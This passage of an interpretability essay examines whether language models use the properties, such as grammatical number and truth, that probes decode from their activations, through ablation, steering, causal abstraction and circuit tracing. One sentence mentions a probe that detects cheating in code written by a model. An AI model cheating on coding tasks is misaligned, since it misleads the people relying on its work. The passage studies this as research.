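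The example also shows a problem with the test for use, which Harding applies one input at a time. Ablating the mistaken activation would move "singular" from 0.2 to 0.5 and probably improve the output. Taken literally, the test would then imply that BERT doesn't use the information when it misrepresents the number. It makes more sense to measure the effect of ablation across the whole task, or only where the reading is right.

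*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches information to a successful probe, use to worse performance after researchers remove the information, and misrepresentation to better performance after they shift it towards the true labels. It cites studies that erased grammatical number from BERT's activations, and concludes that such work is preliminary evidence that language models represent syntax.

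Some philosophers doubt that the third criterion is necessary. Herrmann and Levinstein call it redundant for their account of belief, presumably because a state they score for accuracy can already be inaccurate. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, regards it as a requirement for any good theory of content rather than something that helps determine a state's content. The experiment is worth doing either way, because almost any large disturbance will make a model perform worse, and an edit that improves performance is much harder to produce by accident.

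### Why upstream and downstream evidence belong together

Harding's criteria combine two approaches to content that philosophers have often treated separately. Chalmers distinguishes information principles, which tie content to what a state correlates with, from use principles, which tie content to the processing and behaviour the state leads to. Information principles seem to work well for perception, as when a neuron represents edges because it fires when there are edges. They work less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use principles can cover those concepts, but they often leave several possible contents open.

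Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. Chalmers describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues applied it to the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the language model GPT-J completes with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time to find which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. Researchers can change that layer to make the model say "Rome" instead, and even advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

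The edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the layer may not represent the tower's location. The edit may have changed something narrower, such as which word follows "The Eiffel Tower is in". To find out, researchers would also have to look upstream, at what the activations track across many different sentences.

Baker and colleagues draw a finer distinction between three levels at which scientists talk about representation. At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be potentially usable, meaning it is relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could easily read. At the third, the state must actually affect what happens later. Harding's Information criterion belongs to the first level, or to the second if we allow only simple probes. Her other two criteria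 belong to the third level.

Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. The third, for example, leaves out states that don't affect behaviour yet but will help with later learning. Their example is someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means.

The levels also differ in how they explain error. Suppose an area of the brain responds to electrical outlets that look like faces. At the first level, it represents "face or face-like object". At the second, it misrepresents outlets if we assume its task is to identify people. At the third, an error is an actual failure that the state helped to cause.

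A system can also fail when the state is right but the rest of the system uses it badly, which Baker and colleagues call misuse. Harding's tests can distinguish misuse from misrepresentation. If a probe gives the true label a probability of 0.95 and BERT still predicts the wrong verb, the state needs little correction, and the mistake probably arose in the decoder.

At a conference in 2024, Baker's team asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representation, and which they used in their publications. Some used a lower level in their publications than in their thinking, but nobody did the opposite. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers often mean more by "representation" than their experiments can establish.

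### Probes as stand-ins for the consumer

Harding's tests treat the rest of the model as the decoder and don't identify the consumer. Researchers know every calculation the decoder performs, but they can't directly tell how it treats a property like "singular". Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the ways the decoder might read the property, so the results depend on which probes count as plausible.

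Harding suggests that the probes should resemble the decoder, so that if the decoder is linear, the probes are too. Among equally successful probes, she prefers the simplest. Researchers can also exclude probes that merely memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving the inputs random labels and checking whether a probe of the same design can learn them. If it can, the original probe's success on the real labels may not mean much. Harding recommends training several of the remaining probes and requiring an edit to work on all of them, but she leaves open which probes should count.

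If the set of probes is too narrow, the test can miss a real use. One common way to remove a property is to train a linear probe, delete the direction it uses, train another on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. In the paper that introduced this method, a nonlinear probe could still read the property afterwards. So if the model's output doesn't change after this removal, the decoder may still be using information that the linear probes missed.

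Later layers may also undo an edit made far from the output, as when Othello-GPT restored an original disc. An edit can also push the activation far outside its usual range, making the model behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the property. Harding suggests applying the unembedding after each later layer to see how the model's prediction changes. This in effect makes the decoder only one layer long, which also reduces the number of ways it could plausibly read the property.

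In Baker and colleagues' terms, a probe can be an external user, which takes a state from a system and uses it for a separate purpose. For example, a security device could recognise people by their brain waves, but what a pattern meant to the device would be unrelated to what it meant in the brain. Similarly, when a probe reads truth from a model's activations, the direction it reads may not represent truth in the model. To rule this out completely, researchers have to find the attention heads and MLPs that read the direction.

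### When any mapping is allowed

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. A 2025 result shows that such tests depend heavily on limiting the ways researchers may read the network. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. It might check the left pair, then the right, and then compare the results.

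To test this, researchers look for the part of the activations that corresponds to "the left pair matches". They give the network an input where only the right pair matches, so the correct answer is no. They then replace that part of the activations with its value from another input, where the left pair matches. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, its answer should change to yes. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer measures how well the algorithm fits the network.

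What counts as a "part" of the activations depends on a mapping, which is usually linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, however. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. There are at most as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers. This is true of text.
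2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The proof relies on a mapping that works like a lookup table. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from its activation and assign whatever value the algorithm requires. Because every output is reachable, the mapping can also turn each swapped value into an activation that produces the right answer.

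Experiments showed that such mappings are also a problem in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, it matched untrained language models with random weights in 100% of the swaps. In a trained model with 410 million parameters, a linear mapping came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. The most complicated mapping matched almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had begun to learn the task.

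The flexible mapping didn't always succeed. In a small network for comparing pairs, an algorithm that starts by copying the first object matched only about half of the swaps, which is no better than guessing. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new inputs.

Researchers who allow only linear mappings may therefore miss information that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any mapping, they can learn nothing from a match. Sutter and colleagues compare this dilemma with the older dispute about probes, in which critics worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself.

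Harding's tests are less exposed to this problem because her probes learn from labels such as "singular", without using the model's outputs after an edit. Sutter's mappings learn from those outputs, so they can learn to produce the right answers themselves. But Harding still has to limit which probes count as plausible. If she allowed every possible probe, almost no ablation would be guaranteed to make them all fail.

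*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accepts that even a far-fetched mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense. But it argues that the mapping explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do in new cases. Suppose a child has learned to tell whether two shapes or two faces are the same. If the child has a general state for "these two are the same", that state should also work for arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the state represents sameness only within some narrower range.

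They cite experiments in which this approach succeeded with linear mappings. Researchers found the internal variables that a model used to decide whether a price lay between two numbers. These variables helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly when the prices were in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. This approach would also suit truth directions, since an edit fitted only to statements about cities should work for statements about other topics.

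### Changing one property at a time

Harding's requirement that an edit leave all other properties alone is impossible to meet exactly. Nobody can list every property of a sentence, let alone train a probe for each one. Also, a vector with 1,000 numbers can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, so if the model uses more directions than that, some must overlap. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a similarity of 0.3. Removing the first then changes the reading along the second by 0.3 times the amount removed.

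Harding accepts that researchers can only approximate the requirement. They can check the properties that appear in rival explanations of the model's behaviour, keep the edit as small as possible, and compare it with random edits of the same size. If an algorithm finds the edit in small steps, they can also add a penalty for changing the other probes' answers.

For some simple properties, researchers can instead replace the activation from "The man with the children" with the one from "The men with the children". The two sentences differ in little besides the number of the subject, so the swap should leave most other properties unchanged. But this method assumes that the model correctly represents the sentence about the men, which supplies the new activation. That makes it less suitable for studying misrepresentation, where researchers want to know how the model would have behaved if it had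 represented the original sentence correctly.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well common editing methods work. They used BERT and sentences from Wikipedia similar to "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject without changing that of the last noun before the gap, if this wasn't the subject. They checked the edits with separate probes trained on different sentences.

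Each edit received two scores: completeness measured how thoroughly it changed the target property, and selectivity measured how little it changed the other property. For example, suppose an ablation is meant to bring the probability of "singular" to 0.5, but an independent probe still gives 0.7. The ablation has a completeness of 0.6, because that probability is 0.2 from the goal and the largest possible distance is 0.5. If its selectivity is 0.9, its overall reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 0.72.

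Completeness conflicted with selectivity, and no method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear edits worked better in early and middle layers, and linear edits in later ones. Methods that tried to remove the property were much less reliable than methods that changed it to the opposite value. If this holds more generally, Harding's correction test is more reliable than her ablation test, because correcting a reading means moving it towards a particular value.

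The more reliable edits also changed BERT's behaviour more, so an edit may have no effect because it was poor, even if the model uses the property. Canby and colleagues checked only one other property, but a truth direction has many more potential confounds, such as how likely a statement is and how many people believe it. Harding accepts that if two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no edit can separate them, there may be no fact about which one a state represents.

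### The choice of task and the missing history

Whether a state counts as representing something also depends on the task. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to get through the maze, but it matters if the task is to find food and the rat could climb out. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. Under Harding's definitions, a researcher can conclude only that BERT represents number for a certain task.

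Whether an activation along a truth direction misrepresents a statement can also depend on the measure of goodness. Suppose a model treats "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, and a researcher corrects its activation. If the measure rewards accurate answers, the correction may improve the output, so the original activation would count as a misrepresentation. If the measure rewards predicting what people write, and most of them write "Sydney", the same correction may make the output worse. The original activation would then not count as a misrepresentation, although the model is the same in both cases.

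Harding suggests treating the task as one of Shea's task functions. But a task function needs a stabilising history, while Harding's tests require only a set of inputs and a way to score outputs, both of which a researcher can choose freely. A researcher could score hearts by how loudly they thump, but that wouldn't make thumping their function. An accidental duplicate of a trained model would pass all of Harding's tests, although on Shea's theory its states would have no content.

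Harding leaves this condition out so that people with different theories can add their own requirements. A teleosemanticist would naturally require evidence that training rewarded the task and that the feature helped the model perform it. This requirement would exclude the untrained networks that Sutter and colleagues matched to algorithms. It wouldn't exclude far-fetched mappings in trained networks, so researchers would still need to limit the mappings they allow.

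History could also help with a problem about error that Geiger and colleagues raise. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as matching. We could say that it uses the simple algorithm and misrepresents that pair, or that it uses a more complicated algorithm with an exception for that pair. The second description fits the network perfectly, and under it the network made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, with "the same, or this particular pair" in place of "cat or small fox".

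Geiger and colleagues reply that the simpler algorithm may predict new cases better, or that the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. Teleosemantics offers another reason to prefer the simpler algorithm. If training rewarded the network for answering correctly, the exception played no part in why the network developed as it did. But if the training examples had labelled that pair as matching, training would have rewarded the exception too, and the network's answer would be correct by that standard.

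## Whether models use what truth probes decode

Under Harding's use criterion, a truth direction represents truth only if a model's output gets worse when researchers remove the information the direction carries. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026 on truth directions and other features that probes can decode. Their results seem to conflict, partly because an edit to a model's activations can fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to whether the model uses the decoded property.

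### Prominent features and used features

A feature's prominence in the activations is a poor guide to whether the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two properties of a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits had an odd sum. Each property had its own output, and the networks learned both perfectly, so both mattered equally to the task.

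The easy property still accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. A plot of the activations along their two main directions of variation showed two clusters that matched the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one. When the team pushed the activations along the average difference for either property, they could flip every answer about that property, and only extremely large pushes changed any answers about the other. The hard property needed smaller pushes because it took up less of the variation. Someone who saw only the plot might therefore wrongly conclude that the network ignored the hard property.

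### Splitting a truth probe into features

Nobody designs a language model's features, so researchers must first find out which ones a truth probe depends on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) for Bürger's truth direction in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and told it to label each one "True" or "False" incorrectly. At layer 20, the direction separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98.

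The team then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them in two ways. They ranked them first by how closely each feature's direction d lined up with the probe's direction w, measured by the size of w·d, and then by how much a tiny change in the feature would alter the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

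To find out which features mattered, the team subtracted their contributions from the residual stream and counted how many answers flipped:

| What the team removed | Answers that flipped |
| --- | --- |
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| The 16 features that contributed most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| 16 features that ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
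| The 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing 54 shared features flipped 27% of answers, but the groups of 16 give a fairer comparison. The contrast was also weaker when the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

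The probe's direction clearly affects the output. The features most closely aligned with it have less effect, because a feature can point the same way as the probe but rarely be active on these statements. When the team also accounted for activity, 16 features had nearly the same effect as the whole direction.

It is less clear that the model uses the direction as information about truth. In a test that instructed the model to answer incorrectly on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, which explains part of the imbalance. But factual accuracy also fell from 40% to 33%, so the model followed the instruction better without the features. If it had been using them to determine which answer was incorrect, removing them should have brought accuracy closer to 50%.

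One explanation is that setting these features to zero doesn't make the state neutral. If a feature is active for true statements, its absence may amount to "false", just as an edit to Harding's example could turn "singular" into "plural" instead of removing grammatical number. Another explanation is that the features are closer to a directive, in Millikan's sense, to output "True". Researchers could test this with a task where a statement's truth matters but the answer is some other word.

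The method also depends on how much of the probe's signal the autoencoder preserves. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the signal. Removing the autoencoder's features left the original probe's predictions nearly unchanged, which shows only that the autoencoder had missed most of what the probe used.

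### The best probe is a poor way to steer

Researchers often steer a model by adding a probe's direction to its activations. If nothing happens, they may conclude that the model doesn't use the property, but they may only have pushed in the wrong direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions given by

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

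Here Δμ is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones, Σ describes how much activations vary among true answers or among false ones, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons.

Suppose true answers are on average 1 higher on each of two coordinates, but the second coordinate has nine times the variance of the first. If the coordinates vary independently and λ is zero, the probe's weights are 1 and 1/9. These weights make a good probe because the first coordinate is less noisy. But if later layers respond mainly to the second coordinate, a push along the probe's direction will have little effect on them.

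Sadeghi and Becker tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. They compared pushes that changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could appear more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

The best probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. But the mean difference was better at steering towards true answers. At the same level of side effects, the best truth probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. Across layers, models and the two concepts, the best steering directions lay at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes in 59 of 60 cases. For sentiment, though, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

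A consumer-based theory therefore gives no special reason to treat the best probe as the vehicle of representation. The probe's weights partly reflect the researcher's need to cancel noise, whereas the content depends on the differences that later layers respond to. The mean difference is a better starting point for finding those differences, although the team calculated it from the same dataset on which it made true answers more likely.

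### Removing one copy of several

Ablations have a similar weakness, because a network may store the same information more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the simplest case, a state h = (y, y) that contains the same value twice. If a probe reads the first coordinate and a researcher sets that coordinate to zero, the probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second. If the model also uses the second coordinate, its output won't change.

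Jiang found this kind of redundancy in small networks that had to track something, such as whether they had seen an odd number of ones. After he removed a probe's direction, a new probe usually did about as well as the original. Removing one direction lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9% on this task and a similar one about reordering objects. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe worked or he had removed 100. In nine of ten combinations of task and network, this destroyed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions destroyed at most 4%.

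Language models can show the same redundancy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that probes that identified a text's language often failed after an ablation, but new probes trained on the altered activations were still more than 99.7% accurate. Tiwari and colleagues removed only one truth direction, so their 18% may understate how much Gemma uses information about truth.

Jiang argues that a large drop in accuracy is also inconclusive, because the information may still be there. In networks that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction sometimes reduced accuracy by about a third, yet a new probe could read the depth perfectly. The drop does show that the network relied on the direction or on something that changed with it, even though another copy of the information remained. A consumer-based theory requires a consumer to rely on a particular state, but other states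 can carry the same information. The drop is useful evidence of that reliance if random edits of similar size don't do comparable damage.

### Variables that don't control the answer

Some variables are easy to decode from a model but seem to have no influence on its behavior when researchers manipulate them. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied an effect from economics in which people take different risks after a loss depending on whether the loss is already settled ("realized") or only on paper. Using 756 pairs of prompts, they found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 4B that also separated paper from realized outcomes in new prompts. They then shifted the model's activations along this direction while it chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs.

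The median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength. Steering towards "paper" raised the average bet by about 12 francs, and steering equally strongly towards "realized" raised it by about 7. If the variable controlled the bet, the two should have had opposite effects. Steering also had little effect when the model only had to classify an outcome as paper or realized. The share of "realized" answers rose from 14% to 20%, and accuracy was close to chance even without steering. It may be that the model doesn't use the variable when betting, or that this steering was an ineffective way to change it.

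Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers medical questions. The model sometimes reasoned at length and then gave a wrong answer to a question it usually got right, which Liu calls overthinking. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 ways of steering reliably improved the answers to 1,273 questions. This study had a better control, since the same method did change how often the model refused requests.

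Yet erasing the relevant direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while random erasures barely changed it. Liu attributes the drop to heavy overlap between the direction and information the model needs to answer. The timing may matter too, because a signal that appears only after the model has answered can't have helped produce that answer. The probe read the last token of a finished response, and a probe at the end of the question was right only 54.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

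Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, avoided some of these problems by training a model with only 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. The model has to combine six numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, it can reach 425 with 10 × 50 − 75. If it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it can no longer reach the target, but it may go back to an earlier position. The team could determine exactly whether each position still allowed a solution.

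Probes predicted, with scores of up to about 0.94, whether the final answer would be correct. The team then steered with probe directions, mean differences and vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. No method consistently helped. In one set of tests on 256 puzzles, the best attempts corrected five answers but made three or four correct ones wrong. Since even the optimised vectors didn't consistently help, it is less plausible that the team missed a good direction, at least if one fixed vector could work for every puzzle.

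But we shouldn't expect such a push to improve the model's answers, even if the model does use the information. A driver uses a fuel gauge to decide when to stop for petrol, and moving the needle to "full" doesn't put petrol in the tank. If a state in the puzzle model tracks dead ends, the model probably uses it to decide when to go back. Pushing that state towards "on track" at a dead end would make it misrepresent the position and might keep the model on the wrong path. A better test would push towards "dead end" at a good position and check whether the model went back unnecessarily. Nwadike and colleagues did find that steering changed how often the model went back, but it didn't consistently improve the model's reasoning.

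Liu's experiment has the same limitation. Harding's correction test moves a reading towards the true label, so when a model is failing, the test moves the reading towards "failing". Steering a model towards good performance therefore does not show that it uses information about its performance.

Finally, steering may have an effect that the model's final answers don't show. If the score for "True" is 10 points above the score for "False" and steering reduces the gap to 6, the answer is still "True". In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), one model gave no truthful answers on a certain kind of trial, so its rate of truthful answers couldn't have fallen even if steering had made it less truthful. Recording the scores as well as the final answers would reveal some of these effects.

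### Effects the model never produces by itself

A successful intervention can also mislead, because it may put the model in an unnatural state. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the edge of the disc, the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a case like this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* to explain why patching often creates unnatural states. They found that three common methods, including patching along mean differences, shift activations away from the natural ones.

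An unnatural state is harmless if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect later layers, but it may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a toy network by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues that shows how this can happen. The network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. Normally the second number is zero, so x reaches the output through the third.

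Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces only the state's component along (1, 1, 0) with the component from an input of 5. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit changed the output through the second number, which never varies in normal use, and left the third unchanged. Yet the result makes it look as if the researcher has found the direction that carries x.

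One check is to compare the edit with replacing the whole state at the same place. In this network, the strongest edit along a single direction would move the output about 2.1 times as far as replacing the whole state. This excess suggests that the edit does something the network never does by itself. Researchers can also try to keep edited activations close to natural ones. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), steering follows the curve on which natural activations lie instead of a straight line. It isn't clear how often dormant pathways matter in practice, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites researchers on both sides of that question.

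For Millikan and Shea, such a pathway is irrelevant to content. If it was inactive throughout training, its effects can't explain why the model performed well, so they can't have given the edited direction a function. Some tests that use unnatural states are still informative. Othello-GPT's responses to impossible boards followed the rules of the game across a thousand different positions, which a stray pathway would be unlikely to produce.

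### Wrong encodings and right encodings badly read

To tell whether a model's internal state misrepresents something or is correct but misused, researchers have to compare what the state indicates with the truth in individual cases, and then correct the state where it is wrong.

| Reading of the state | Effect of moving it to the true label | Likely source of the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
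| Wrong | The answer improves | The state misrepresented the property |
| Wrong | The answer stays wrong | A fault elsewhere, or an ineffective edit |
| Right | Little or nothing to correct | Later processing, if the probe reads what the model would use |

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, come closest to showing that a model's internal state can be correct while the rest of the model reads it badly. They gave eight models causal questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense, as in an imaginary world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer the evidence supported at least 97% of the time, but the models' own "yes" or "no" was right only 35% to 53% of the time.

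One experiment tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used the decoded direction by swapping cause and effect in 30 questions. Removing the direction eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions of each question, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. However, a method designed to erase all linear information about the correct label eliminated only 22% of the difference. The direction may therefore carry something besides that label, such as how the question is phrased.

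Pushing the state along the direction didn't reliably change the answers. Replacing the entire state with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But the team did this at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the replacement may already have contained the other question's answer, so the result doesn't show that the original state encoded the causes correctly.

The best evidence comes from changing the question's format. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when it had to say whether one thing caused another, but 99% of the time when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. The story was the same in both cases. Since information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the states at the story's tokens were also the same if the question came afterwards. The model evidently had the information it needed and failed when processing the ordinary question.

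That conclusion doesn't depend on the probe, whose labels Ding and Zhang acknowledge were partly confounded with the questions' format. They wrote more carefully controlled questions to rule this out, and the probe again did very well in the main test. But the model's own answers did too, so there was no gap between the two to explain. A direction trained on one wording also transferred poorly to others, with an average accuracy of 67%.

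Sadeghi and Becker instead sorted errors by behaviour. They asked each question six times and picked out wrong answers to questions the model got right on another attempt. Steering towards "unknown" corrected between 3% and 11% of these errors, but random pushes corrected about as many. This method can't distinguish a correct state that the model reads unreliably from a state that is itself ambiguous, because either could produce an occasional correct answer.

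The puzzle model would be well suited to the full test. Researchers could collect cases where the model failed to leave a dead end and check whether a probe had detected the dead end. If the probe had missed it, they could correct the model's internal state and see whether the model went back. Otherwise, they would look for the fault in later processing.

For truth directions, the test would need ordinary wrong answers, which Tiwari's experiment doesn't provide because the model was told to answer wrongly. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards true answers on TruthfulQA, but they didn't first separate the questions on which the probe was wrong from those on which it was right. The improvement could therefore come from correcting states that misrepresented the truth, or from strengthening correct states that later layers had given too little weight.

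## Finding the components that read a feature

An experiment can show that a model's answers depend on a truth direction without showing which part of the model uses it. On a consumer-based theory, that part's function determines what the direction represents. Landau and Keren therefore recommend mechanistic interpretability, which traces how a network's components work together, to anyone who wants to know what large models represent.

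The search is harder than it was for beavers or bees. Llama-3-8B has 20 layers above layer 12, with 640 attention heads and nearly 290,000 MLP neurons, all of which can read what an earlier layer has added to the residual stream.

### Candidate consumers

An attention head can read a direction in three ways. It multiplies the residual stream x at each position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. How strongly position i attends to an earlier position j depends on

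score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √n

where n is the length of the query. The head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, uses them to average the values, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i after one more matrix multiplication.

A direction that enters an attention head's query affects where the current position attends. If it enters the key, it affects whether later positions attend to this one, and if it enters the value, it affects what they copy. A truth direction could therefore serve very different functions. A head that reads it through the key might only use it to direct later tokens' attention to the end of a claim, while a head that reads it through the value could copy information about whether the claim is true to the position where the model answers.

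An MLP neuron reads the vector at its own position by computing w·x + b, so it can combine a truth direction with other information, such as an instruction to answer incorrectly. The unembedding reads only the final vector. If only the unembedding read a truth direction, the direction's content would be close to a command to output "True".

Later tokens can also read a state long after the model produced it. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studied a model prompted to write sentences of a given length. Three heads in layer 18 read the stored length from the prompt token that specified it. Their combined output grew as the sentence went on and peaked just before the target length.

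Outside the network, tools that run code the model writes, graders that score its answers and users who act on them all read the model's output, so the direction affects them only through the model's own components. A probe that monitors the model reads the direction itself. But it can help determine what the direction represents only if developers use it to train or select models, because otherwise it doesn't help explain why the direction is there.

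### From a feature to its readers

The quickest way to look for components that read a feature is to compare weights. If a feature writes along (0.6, 0.8), a neuron with input weights (1, 0.5) receives 1.0 from each unit of the feature, while a neuron with weights (0.8, −0.6) receives nothing. For a head's value input, the corresponding measure for a direction d is the size of W_V d. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly ranks small pieces of a model's weight matrices by how well they align with what each head reads and writes.

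A high score shows only that a component could read the feature. An attention head, for example, may never attend to the tokens where the feature is active, or another signal may cancel the feature's effect. Researchers therefore also intervene on the model as it runs.

Researchers can first find out when information leaves a token by replacing the state at that token one layer at a time. In the countdown study, replacing the state at the token that originally held the length had no effect after layer 18, so other positions must have read the length by then. The researchers therefore examined the attention heads in layer 18.

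Path patching then tests whether one head, B, reads what one earlier component, A, wrote. B's input is the sum of everything that earlier components have written. Researchers replace A's term in that sum with its value from another prompt, but only in the input to B's query, key or value, so every other component still receives A's original output. If the model's answer shifts, B reads A's output.

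Kevin Wang and colleagues used this method in 2022 on GPT-2 small, with sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. "Name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Other heads write a signal that the name movers read through their queries, which turns their attention away from the repeated name. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) objects that this work identified the heads but not what their computations mean. It splits the weights themselves into parts that read and write features, and identifies a head whose output lets later layers detect that the previous token was a name.

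Patching every pair of components would take too long in a large model. Transcoders, which Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues used to find circuits in 2024, make the search easier. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input while using only a few features at a time. Each feature has a vector e that reads from the residual stream and a vector d that writes to it. If feature 1 has activation a, it contributes

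a × (d₁ · e₂)

to the input of feature 2. An attribution graph collects all such contributions for one prompt, and Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built graphs of this kind for their company's models in 2025.

These graphs describe the transcoders, which only approximate the MLPs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, add that the graphs don't fully explain why heads attend where they do and are clean only for one prompt at a time. The features are also hard to name. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a feature in Gemma 3 12B that fires on the first digit of numbers, and interprets it as a constraint to answer with a number. This label rests partly on correlation, as do the names of sparse autoencoder features.

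### A circuit traced from end to end

Gao and colleagues did not need a replacement network because they trained transformers on Python code in a way that made them easier to trace. They forced most weights to be zero during training, so that in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which researchers can follow by hand.

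One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works like this:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP write two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 reads the first signal through its key, so the token that has to close the string attends to the opening mark.
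3. The same head reads the second signal through its value and copies it to the current position. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative one to a single mark.

When the team froze each node outside the circuit at its own average activation, the model still did the task almost perfectly. Removing the circuit's few nodes severely harmed performance.

The circuit fits Millikan's scheme well, with the neuron as the producer and the head's value input as the consumer. Copying the second signal helped the model only when a positive signal coincided with a double mark, so the signal represents which mark opened the string. The first signal shows where a string opened.

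A second circuit, for closing nested lists, shows how tracing can explain an error. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head reads this average through its query. If the average is high enough, the model closes two lists instead of one. But the average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets that average 0.2 after 10 tokens average only 0.05 after 40. The team therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

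On Shea's theory, the state represents depth and misrepresents it in long lists, while the head that reads it works as usual. Someone could instead say that the average correctly represents how dense the brackets are, but density helped the model only because it usually went with depth, like the brightness of the lamp on Shea's workbench.

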